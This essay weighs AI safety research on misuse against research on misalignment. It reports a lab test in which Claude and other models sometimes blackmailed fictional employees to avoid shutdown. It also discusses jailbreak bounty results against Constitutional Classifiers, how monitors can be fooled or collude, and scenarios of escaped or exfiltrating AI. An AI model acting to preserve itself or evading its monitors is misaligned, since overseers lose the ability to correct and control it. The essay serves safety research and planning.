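# Dividing AI safety research between nearer misuse risk and later misalignment risk

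## The two kinds of risk and the question of priority

Much AI safety research concerns two risks, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by getting its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Many people in the field expect catastrophic misuse to become possible some time before a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe by itself, and some of them infer that researchers should prioritize misuse. This inference matters a good deal because the field has few researchers and limited money, but the expected timing alone is not enough to justify it.

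### What separates misuse from misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the large AI developer Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI system. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a model with an instinctive bias left over from training as well as one that deceives on purpose. It leaves aside mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow, and harms that arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault.

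Their example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Smaller cases are already on record. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on people who had used Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

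The best-known examples of misalignment come from laboratory tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one of the company's own in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. When testers told Claude that they were about to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, though nobody had asked it to. Models from the other major developers often did the same. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cautions that researchers deliberately stage such situations, with conflicting instructions and threats of shutdown, to find out what a model might do. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody intended and that developers would recognise only in retrospect. That is a fair reason to take the test seriously, but it doesn't show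 how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

Misuse and misalignment call for different work. To prevent misuse, developers build safeguards that stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run a second program (a classifier) that flags such requests, or check who the user is. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims intended for them, and to check that they do.

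Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, found the distinction between the two risks unhelpful when she thought through particular scenarios. In one, AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they neither own nor care about. The damage is not exactly the goal of either the people or the AI.

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that it is easy to tell a person's act from a machine's while AI systems are tools. Once they are agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, misuse will mostly consist of telling an agent to go off and do something, and what follows will look much the same as if the agent had started by itself. He found the same overlap in the technical work. Monitoring users and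 monitoring models require much of the same machinery. A model that behaves well until some input makes it change course is a similar problem whether an attacker planted the trigger or the model acquired it in training. When a message from one AI system makes another misbehave, the second has in effect been jailbroken, as when a human user gets a model to drop its safeguards. Ngo suggested thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, since defenders mostly do not need to know which members are in charge.

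Shah and colleagues concede that their areas overlap and that many real scenarios would combine them. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own parameters. They keep the areas separate because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad AI systems, and they expect a mixed case to mainly need both kinds of defence.

The distinction seems worth keeping for dividing up research, though it is imperfect. An identity check may keep a terrorist away from a model, but it has no effect on the model's own aims. Successful alignment can make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what it is told will also do so for a bad user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the two risks are in tension in this way and that some alignment techniques may increase the risk of misuse. Ngo's point holds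 best for monitoring. Nobody has to choose between the risks when the same work helps against both, so the dispute over priority concerns work that does not.

### Why many people expect misuse first

A person who wants to do harm already has a purpose, the ability to act physically, money, and the freedom to move about and try again after a failure. They need an AI system only for what they lack, which is often expertise. Amodei's 2026 essay describes this in terms of motive and ability. Someone able to make and release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and much to lose, while people who would like to kill at random mostly lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 14 people but did not have the ability to use contagious agents. A model that could guide an untrained person through each step would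 give the ability to people who have the motive, even if the model had no aims of its own.

A misaligned system acting alone has to do everything itself. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives three reasons why this is harder for weaker models. They are less likely to be deceiving their developers undetected. People also give them little freedom and check their work, at least where errors would be serious. And a system that escaped its developer would still have to out-compete the humans trying to stop it from taking power. The post gives rough estimates of the risk, assuming the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI that triples the speed of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is closer to 5% for AI that speeds research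 up tenfold, and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate the research fully. These are one writer's guesses, which the post calls very uncertain, but they show that the writer expects the danger to stay small for a while and then climb steeply.

The argument for expecting misuse risk before misalignment risk is that a harmful person needs a helpful tool, while an AI system acting on its own needs broad autonomous ability, and helpful tools come first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* reaches a similar view through different reasoning. It suggests that many of the most dangerous capabilities might arrive before AI powerful enough to transform society.

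Amodei (2023) gave an early and prominent public statement of the order in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, presented to a United States Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. The testimony sorted the risks of AI by time. Short-term risks were those of existing systems, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Long-term risks, which had no date, would grow as systems gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world, and at the extreme they included a threat to humanity as a whole.

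Amodei based the medium-term date on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Models at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the difficult steps in two or three years unless developers took precautions. In his spoken remarks, which Hendrix (2023) reproduced in *Transcript*, he said he concentrated on the medium-term risks because they were both imminent and severe.

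The testimony is more complicated than "misuse first". Its long-term category also includes misuse, since a bad actor could turn a highly autonomous system to harm. Amodei thought it might be best for policymakers to approach long-term risks indirectly, through nearer risks that would "serve as practice", because the long-term ones were abstract and distant. He did not propose that researchers wait. The testimony describes Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as meant to help with long-term risks one day, and it recommends testing whether autonomous systems could escape control.

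It was also a forecast of what models would be able to do, not of what would happen, since a model may be able to help with an attack that nobody attempts or that safeguards prevent. The claim that misalignment risk comes later is shakier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written that September, recalls that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way. He now worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, the gap between the two risks, which had no stated length, has shrunk to about a year, at least for damage on that scale. Such damage requires a much less capable AI system than taking over the world does. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that although abilities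 which could undermine human control have improved in tests, the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how they would scale up to a real loss of control.

### First, largest, and most worth another researcher

Even if the order is correct, it shows only which risk comes first. Which risk is larger is a separate question that depends on both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. In his testimony, Amodei put the threat to humanity as a whole in the long-term category, so the later risk was the larger one, at least in severity. Neither answer settles where one more researcher would do the most good, which is what someone choosing a job or awarding a grant has to decide.

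A common way of thinking about that third question came out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited means. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* lists the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours among the framework's users. Importance, or scale, is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would make. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* reports that 80,000 Hours made this more exact by asking what share of the problem would disappear if the resources spent on it doubled. The answer might be anywhere from 10% to 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for a slow one. Neglectedness is how little effort others devote, or will devote, to the problem.

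Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the most useful tasks, and because a researcher who joins ten others enlarges the effort by a tenth, while one who joins a thousand enlarges it by a thousandth. It is still only a rule of thumb, since a field may be empty because nobody can make progress in it. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. Together, the three factors are meant to estimate marginal value, which is the reduction in risk from one more unit of effort, given what others are already doing.

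Suppose a village's river will flood the school cellar next month, and its only bridge will become unsafe in about five years. Fifty people have signed up to fill sandbags, though forty would be enough. Nobody has started on the bridge, which needs a survey, a design, permits and then construction, and this will take about four years in all. The fifty-first volunteer should begin the survey, even though the flood will come first. If only three people had signed up for the sandbags, or if the surveyors could learn nothing about the bridge until the water drops next summer, she should fill sandbags instead. The date of the flood matters in each case, but to choose well she also needs to know how many others are coming and what can be done about the bridge now.

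The right division also depends on who is choosing. A single researcher can take the rest of the field as given and has particular skills, so a virologist and an interpretability specialist may rightly reach different answers from the same view of the risks. A company is responsible for the models it releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) traces misuse to the safeguards that a developer builds and tests, and loss of control to how carefully it trains a model and whether it will hold one back. A company with a dangerous model ready for release cannot leave either job to others on the grounds that they are better suited to it. A funder moves enough money to change which work is neglected, and has to ask whether a grant adds work or pays for work that would have happened anyway. No one is in charge of the field as a whole, and its division of effort is the sum of all these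 decisions. Advice to go where few people are working is sound for the next researcher but goes wrong if a thousand people take it at once.

Several considerations bear on how to divide effort between misuse and misalignment, and they may conflict. The order of the risks bears most directly on urgency, because a catastrophe that comes early leaves less time to prepare. The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* relies on similar reasoning when it puts human abuse of AI ahead of AI takeover. Feedback is whether researchers find out soon after trying something that it worked. Lead time is how long the research must take even with plenty of people, because some steps have to wait for others. Neglectedness here takes into account the effort that will arrive later, once a danger is obvious to everybody. Incentives are the commercial and legal reasons that companies have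 to do some of the work unprompted. The last consideration is who else could do the work. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that society can meet most misuse threats with existing means, such as those it uses to stop bioterrorists, whereas misalignment has resisted years of effort by specialists.

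## Two exchanges on whether to work on misuse first, 2023 and 2025

The simplest argument for working on misuse first is that humanity has to survive an earlier danger before it can face a later one. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, makes this argument in terms of probability. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund then investing in AI safety, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 15% if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) arrives. According to the post, that estimate makes sense only if humanity has already survived people deliberately using slightly weaker systems to do harm. The overall risk of a misalignment catastrophe is therefore 15% multiplied by the chance of surviving that long. The writer thought this chance was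 the dominant factor and that money would be better spent on improving it.

In the discussion below the post, the writer put the overall risk from misalignment well below 5%. For deliberate harm alone to lower the risk that far, it would need more than a two-in-three chance of ending humanity first. The writer's other reasons were that work against misuse might also make misalignment less likely, and that the difficulty of preventing misuse might slow AI research, as moratoriums slowed research on nuclear and biological weapons.

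One commenter objected that early harm removes the later risk only if it is severe enough to destroy humanity, and that misuse of weaker systems did not seem that severe. The writer replied that somebody might order every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. The commenter answered that this would become possible only very shortly before AI was dangerous without such an order, so preventing it would gain little time. The objection is a good one, because a pandemic that killed ten million people would be reason enough to work on misuse but would still leave the survivors with the alignment problem.

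The post also claimed that anyone who could stop an AI system from obeying a cunning adversary would almost certainly have stopped it from doing harm that nobody asked for. Another commenter split the task into preventing the system from doing harm of its own accord and preventing people with bad intentions from commanding it. Developers can make progress on the second part, for instance by screening users, without making any on the first.

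David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, made a more careful claim in a 2023 comment, now in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that people have to deal with misuse sooner than with accidents because catastrophic misuse becomes possible with less advanced technology. As with the flood and the bridge, an earlier deadline does not settle which work should start first. Dalrymple was developing a long-range plan for AI whose safety people could check by mathematical proof, and he gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

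In an exchange that began in December 2023, the participants discussed whether work on misuse would otherwise go undone and whether an extra researcher could speed it up.

### O'Gara and Greenblatt on refusals and monitoring

Aidan O'Gara argued for more work on misuse in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023). Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when somebody designs inputs to make it fail. Developers had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but O'Gara worried that the refusals did not hold. He considered biological terrorism the most serious case. He accepted that models at the time lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than textbooks or a search engine, but he cited Amodei's forecast that this could soon change.

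His evidence came from published attacks on the leading models. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 misbehaved in 46.9% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2.1%. Under another group's attack, Claude 2 did worse than GPT-4, with failure rates of 61.0% and 42.5% respectively. A model's low failure rate under one attack was evidently a poor predictor of its failure rate under another.

O'Gara did not expect a quick solution. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness over a decade, but Nicholas Carlini, a leading figure in the field, estimated that 90% of the published defences were roughly useless. On a standard test of sorting small pictures into ten categories, the most robust models still failed on 30% of the pictures, even though the attacker could make only limited changes. Redwood Research had tried to build a system that would never describe someone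 getting hurt, and fell well short. After it published the work, one person found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes.

This record suggests that the problem will not go away by itself, but it also gives reason to expect little from one more researcher. O'Gara answered that earlier work had often studied an artificial setting in which the attacker could only slightly alter an existing picture. A company that offers its model through an API, which lets outsiders use the model while it stays on the company's computers, can watch for suspicious activity, block users and adapt to new attacks. Even a partial defence would stop people who lacked the skill to get round it.

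In the discussion he wrote that robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work, so he was not asking for misuse to come first. He expected the field to reach 10,000 people later in the decade and worried that the few research directions popular at the time could not absorb them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with nearly all of the post but thought O'Gara underestimated the other ways to prevent misuse. The following month, he expanded his comment into *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024). Much of his case rests on attackers needing a lot of help. He considered a small team without top expertise that would get stuck while making a biological weapon and need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. The team would have to send the model at least hundreds of queries, giving the company many chances to notice.

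For biology, he proposed leaving virology and synthetic biology out of the general model's training data. Customers who needed those subjects would use a separate model, for which they might have to submit a passport and pay perhaps five times as much. A varied set of automated monitors would check the queries and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so. The company would cut off anyone the experts found seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI. Users would get no warning beforehand, so they could not keep adjusting their queries until something worked. To test the system, the company would have a team of biologists and AI specialists try about 50 dangerous queries. The system would pass only if the team was very likely to trigger an alarm.

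He thought preventing cybercrime required less precision. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model not much better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He roughly estimated that a company could let through up to 100,000 malicious queries and still keep the damage below $100 million.

O'Gara replied that the plan still relied on automated monitors, which attackers could also fool, and that replacing them with people would be expensive. He imagined a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries, each of which takes a reviewer 15 seconds to read. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, reviewing them all would cost between $6.25 and $18.75 of the $20. A monitor that could reliably discard 99% of queries as safe would cut that cost by 99%, but only if attackers could not get it to discard theirs.

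Greenblatt answered with a calculation. He assumed that reviewers can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, that a dangerous query has only a 5% chance of being among them, and that an attacker needs 100 dangerous queries. The chance that all 100 get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company would catch the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how many queries an attacker needs. The same monitor catches an attacker who needs 30 queries about 79% of the time, and one who needs 10 about 40% of the time. Greenblatt said he was not a biosecurity expert and acknowledged that a handful of very good answers might be enough, though he doubted it. The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the monitors don't recognise may be nearly as safe on the hundredth query as on the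 first. Greenblatt relied on using varied monitors and withholding information from users to make this unlikely.

He also considered the case where more than 200 people tried, since one of them might succeed by luck. Under his rule, once the FBI had more than three open investigations, the company should either close the biology service or pay for enough extra review to make failure five times less likely.

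O'Gara thought Claude 2 could probably meet this standard already. He still worried that defence might get harder, especially for models that accept images as well as text, and that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. The two largely agreed that simple monitoring might be cheap and fairly effective, and that better robustness would make it cheaper. This left O'Gara's case weaker than when he started, because if the monitoring works, an extra robustness researcher mostly saves companies money and provides some insurance against harder conditions.

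### The case against misuse work even if safeguards are hard

Greenblatt doubted that most people who wanted to do the most good should work on misuse through an API, and he would have doubted it even if the safeguards had looked difficult. He argued that large-scale cybercrime and persuasion would take so many queries that society would probably notice before the damage became equivalent to more than 10 million deaths. Governments could then restrict access to powerful models. He was not convinced that AI help made a biological attack with more than 100 million deaths much more likely, because the attackers would still have to do the physical work and few competent people want to kill on that scale. He acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did disagreed, partly because of information they considered too dangerous to publish. He added that companies have their own reason to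 prevent serious misuse, since it would threaten their business.

O'Gara pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about rogue AI systems. Greenblatt only partly agreed, because human attackers have to ask the right questions, avoid detection by monitors and solve whatever the model cannot. An AI system that had escaped its developer would supply the skill and persistence itself, and could spend six months and tens of thousands of queries on a weapon without any company watching. It might also be hard to shut down once people noticed it.

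Another participant argued that misuse mattered politically because governments would regulate powerful models only once somebody had demonstrated the danger. The reply was that tests of dangerous capabilities demonstrate the danger, but safeguards do not. Both count as work on misuse, so the distinction matters to anyone choosing a project.

Later developments have weakened the cybercrime estimate most. Damage of $100 million from 100,000 queries is $1,000 a query, which is plausible when a hacker asks a chatbot for help. An agent that can work through a long task from one instruction may do far more damage per request, so counting requests is no longer a good way to limit harm. But such an agent also leaves a longer record for a monitor to read.

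The premise that somebody will notice has held up better. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude shows that a company can find some of its worst users, but not how many it missed. Under Greenblatt's threshold of 10 million deaths, a great deal of harm could also occur before anyone acts.

His biology plan has a similar weak point. He assumed that the model would give advice that human experts could provide but would refuse to share. In the discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a commenter accepted a layered defence for the near term but asked what would happen once models were better than any human at tasks relevant to weapons. The commenter saw early signs of this in AlphaFold, an AI system that seemed to predict how proteins fold better than experts could. A model like that might need fewer queries to be dangerous, and the experts reading its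 answers might not understand them.

### The 2025 exchange over Anthropic's safeguards team

By 2025 Anthropic had built part of what Greenblatt described and was hiring people to improve it. The advertisement, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, said the company had activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in case the model could provide uplift (an increase in a person's ability to do harm). Classifiers and probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) examined every turn of every conversation with its Opus models. Anthropic activated the protections within the period Amodei had forecast to the Senate, but it did so as a precaution, which does not establish that the model could have guided anyone through an attack.

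The advertisement also described a difficulty that had received little attention in 2023. Monitors have to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones on the same subject, and in cybersecurity it is extremely hard to tell an attacker from someone doing legitimate security work. Greenblatt's calculation allowed the company to flag one query in a thousand. If many honest customers ask the same things as criminals, the company has to flag far more queries or let more criminals through.

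A commenter objected that this work would reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would. They thought that misuse was the smaller risk and that misuse through an API was much closer to being solved, or at least to having a cheap solution. They argued that most of the API risk came from other companies' models and that work on Anthropic's safeguards probably wouldn't transfer to them, while its work on misalignment might improve safety at several companies. Misusers could also avoid APIs by using stolen models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The commenter believed that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They concluded that most people who could do the job could do something better.

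Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's safeguards work, replied that safeguards at one company can raise standards at others. He did not dispute the importance of alignment. He had just come from Google DeepMind and said Anthropic's actions had meaningfully influenced him there. When someone asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing its safeguards research, he said it planned to.

Orr's experience shows that ideas do spread between companies, although it is one example, from someone who was recruiting. Another company can copy a published method for training classifiers, but it cannot copy Anthropic's monitoring staff and may not want to pay to run a classifier on every conversation. So the commenter was too pessimistic about research that Anthropic publishes, but had a stronger point about the daily work of protecting its own product. An applicant would want to know which kind of work the job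 involved.

The advertisement is mixed evidence on whether misuse through an API is nearly solved. The company called the task hard and was hiring at every level, so it did not consider the work finished. But it was also willing to pay for the work, and someone who takes such a job may only do what the next applicant would have done.

### Whether work on safeguards transfers to misalignment

Another commenter on the advertisement thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that its methods, and the policies it helped bring about, might also help against misalignment. They had no firm view of how much would carry over, but found it reasonable to think the benefit could be comparable to that of a job on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who chose projects with misalignment in mind. They still advised people worried about misalignment to work on it directly, unless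 those people had a strong comparative advantage in safeguards or an especially exciting project.

How much misuse work transfers to misalignment depends a good deal on the safeguard. A monitor that reads a model's outputs can look for misconduct by the model as well as by the user, which is the overlap Ngo found. Greenblatt had given a more specific example in the 2023 discussion. Hiding part of the conversation from a monitor can make it harder to fool, but also makes its judgments less accurate. Researchers face the same tradeoff when they use one AI system to check another's code. A monitor that sees too much can collude with the system it is checking, but one that sees too little cannot tell whether the code is sound. Learning to handle this tradeoff for misuse would teach researchers something useful about misalignment.

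Passport checks, bans and reports to the police are different, because they work by identifying and deterring people. Learning to tell a student's question about viruses from a terrorist's also does little to show whether a model is deceiving its developer. The transfer argument therefore supports particular safeguards projects much better than it supports safeguards as a whole. It is also an odd argument for putting misuse first, since it justifies misuse work by its benefits for misalignment. An applicant who finds it convincing still has reason to ask whether working on misalignment directly would achieve more.

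### How long an API safeguard can protect

The objection about open-weight models is the easiest to check against later evidence. On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that these models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

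Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. By this measure, the 6 to 12 months given in the 2025 exchange was too long even at the time. A shorter lag strengthens the objection, because a dangerous ability that a company withholds from its customers becomes available elsewhere sooner.

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be close to eight months, which is within the range the commenter assumed. The correction may not apply, since Epoch's index is a different measure. The comparison may also be biased, because testers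 often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. None of these figures measures the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* explains why the lag matters. A company can monitor a model behind an API, limit how often people use it, refuse requests and withdraw access. Once the parameters are public, anyone can run the model on their own machine and may be able to train its refusals away. They can also train it further on the subjects the developer wanted to restrict, which might undo some of the benefit of leaving biology out of the original training data. The 2022 LessWrong post gave a mild example. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E blocked pictures of famous people and pornography. A similar model, Stable Diffusion, soon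 became available to everyone, and both were among the first things people made with it.

Greenblatt had limited his argument to misuse through an API and treated stolen and openly released models as a separate question. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, the version of his post on Redwood Research's site, likewise covers what a company serving AI systems to customers could do. O'Gara had stated openly that his case depended on closed models being the more dangerous ones for the next few years. They still are, but open models are only some months behind.

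Closed-model companies may have some influence over the length of the lag. Orr believes that open-weight developers keep up largely through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leading companies paused, he expects that these developers would also slow down, at least for a while, because a distilled model that is five months behind does not give its developer the means to catch up. He is less sure about the longer run, since having no stronger models to distill might push them to solve the hard problems themselves. If he is right about distillation, stopping competitors from copying a model through its API might delay dangerous open-weight models for longer than any refusal could.

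On Epoch's average, even a perfect API safeguard keeps a given level of ability from a determined attacker for about four months. Protection continues after that because the safeguard also covers the company's next, more capable model. But each new danger is only delayed, and the value of the delay depends on whether other people use it to patch software, prepare vaccines or persuade open-weight developers to hold a model back.

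## Classifiers against weapons misuse: research with quick feedback

A safeguard meant to delay a danger is useful only if it works, and a developer can test that within weeks. Anthropic's work on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a clear example of research with good feedback, and the company has published detailed results.

### How the classifiers work

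In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its safeguards on the great majority of questions in a subject. They focused on these because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that worked on one question in ten would not get such a person through all the steps.

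The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many questions and answers in each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize requests worded in different ways. They also add a set of harmless questions.

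Researchers train two classifiers on this collection. One checks the user's message. The other checks the model's answer as it appears and estimates, after each word or part of a word, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. To cover a new danger, researchers can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain, without collecting requests from real criminals.

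### The tests of 2025

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes, and about 183 of them were active over two months. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer.

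Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but none answered more than five in full detail. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computing, and ran automated tests on it. Against a large set of generated jailbreak attempts, Claude alone blocked 14%, while Claude with the classifiers blocked over 95%. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier prototype, which refused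 nearly half its traffic, and not on this version.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the safeguards on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

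### What changed in the later version

Further testing showed that the system was weaker because it judged questions and answers separately. An answer that looks harmless alone may be plainly dangerous when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. Testers found serious flaws in the new system less than half as often, but the screening took 50% more computation.

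The researchers reduced the compute needed by screening in two stages. In the final design, a probe checks every conversation using internal activity that the model already produces, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to stop the answer. The probe can flag conversations liberally because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

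The table gives results for the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. A serious flaw means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Serious flaws | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Screening cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
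| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7%, and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fall in refusals is less impressive than it sounds, because the 0.38% was a rise too small to be statistically significant in the 2025 sample, and in the side-by-side comparison refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%. Both intermediate designs refused harmless queries less often than the final one.

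The robustness figure for the final system is also based on a single flaw. A system no better than the oldest one would have shown 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 queries, but about 12% of the time it would have shown one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, although testers build on their earlier attempts. The evidence that reading both sides helps is stronger, since the three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools.

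### Why the feedback is quick

Sharma and colleagues could define failure in advance as a detailed answer to a question on a fixed list. People can look for such answers in today's models, so the researchers did not have to wait for a terrorist or a more capable model. They also chose questions whose answers were not themselves hazardous, so they could give the questions to outsiders and pay for successful attempts.

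A successful attack leaves an exact record of what happened. One report in the first bounty programme seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let some text through after the classifier triggered. The classifier had worked, and the engineers knew to fix the error.

Researchers can also try a new design on old attacks without recruiting anyone. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose attempts they had never used for training. A probe that read every layer of the model let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. People still have to try to break the new design itself, but this need not take long either. Anthropic opened its public demonstration on 3 February and published the results on the 13th. A team could plausibly test a fix against recorded attacks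 within days and against people soon afterwards.

The tests also measure how often a safeguard refuses requests and how much computing it uses. The share of attacks blocked means little without these figures, because a classifier that refused everything would block every attack. The team could see at once from the prototype's 44% refusal rate what to work on next. Misalignment researchers seldom get such clear results, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

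Government testers have also seen safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an institute researcher, Davies (2025) describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Seven hours is not long for a determined expert, but it gives a company more chance to notice the attempt. Davies credits the gains to investment in engineering, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks. This suggests that safeguards will not improve just because models do, and need continued work.

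### Blocked answers and prevented attacks

These tests all count answers, but the safeguard is meant to prevent attacks. Sharma and colleagues connect the two with a simple model based on their most successful tester. At each step of making a weapon, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If a process had ten steps that each required a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). They suggest that the classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long processes, but call the model illustrative. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and a real attacker might find missing answers in a textbook or get them from a colleague.

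The number of blocked answers can also understate the protection, because a jailbroken model may give worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. This did not reassure them much, because the gap between the two lower scores suggested that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

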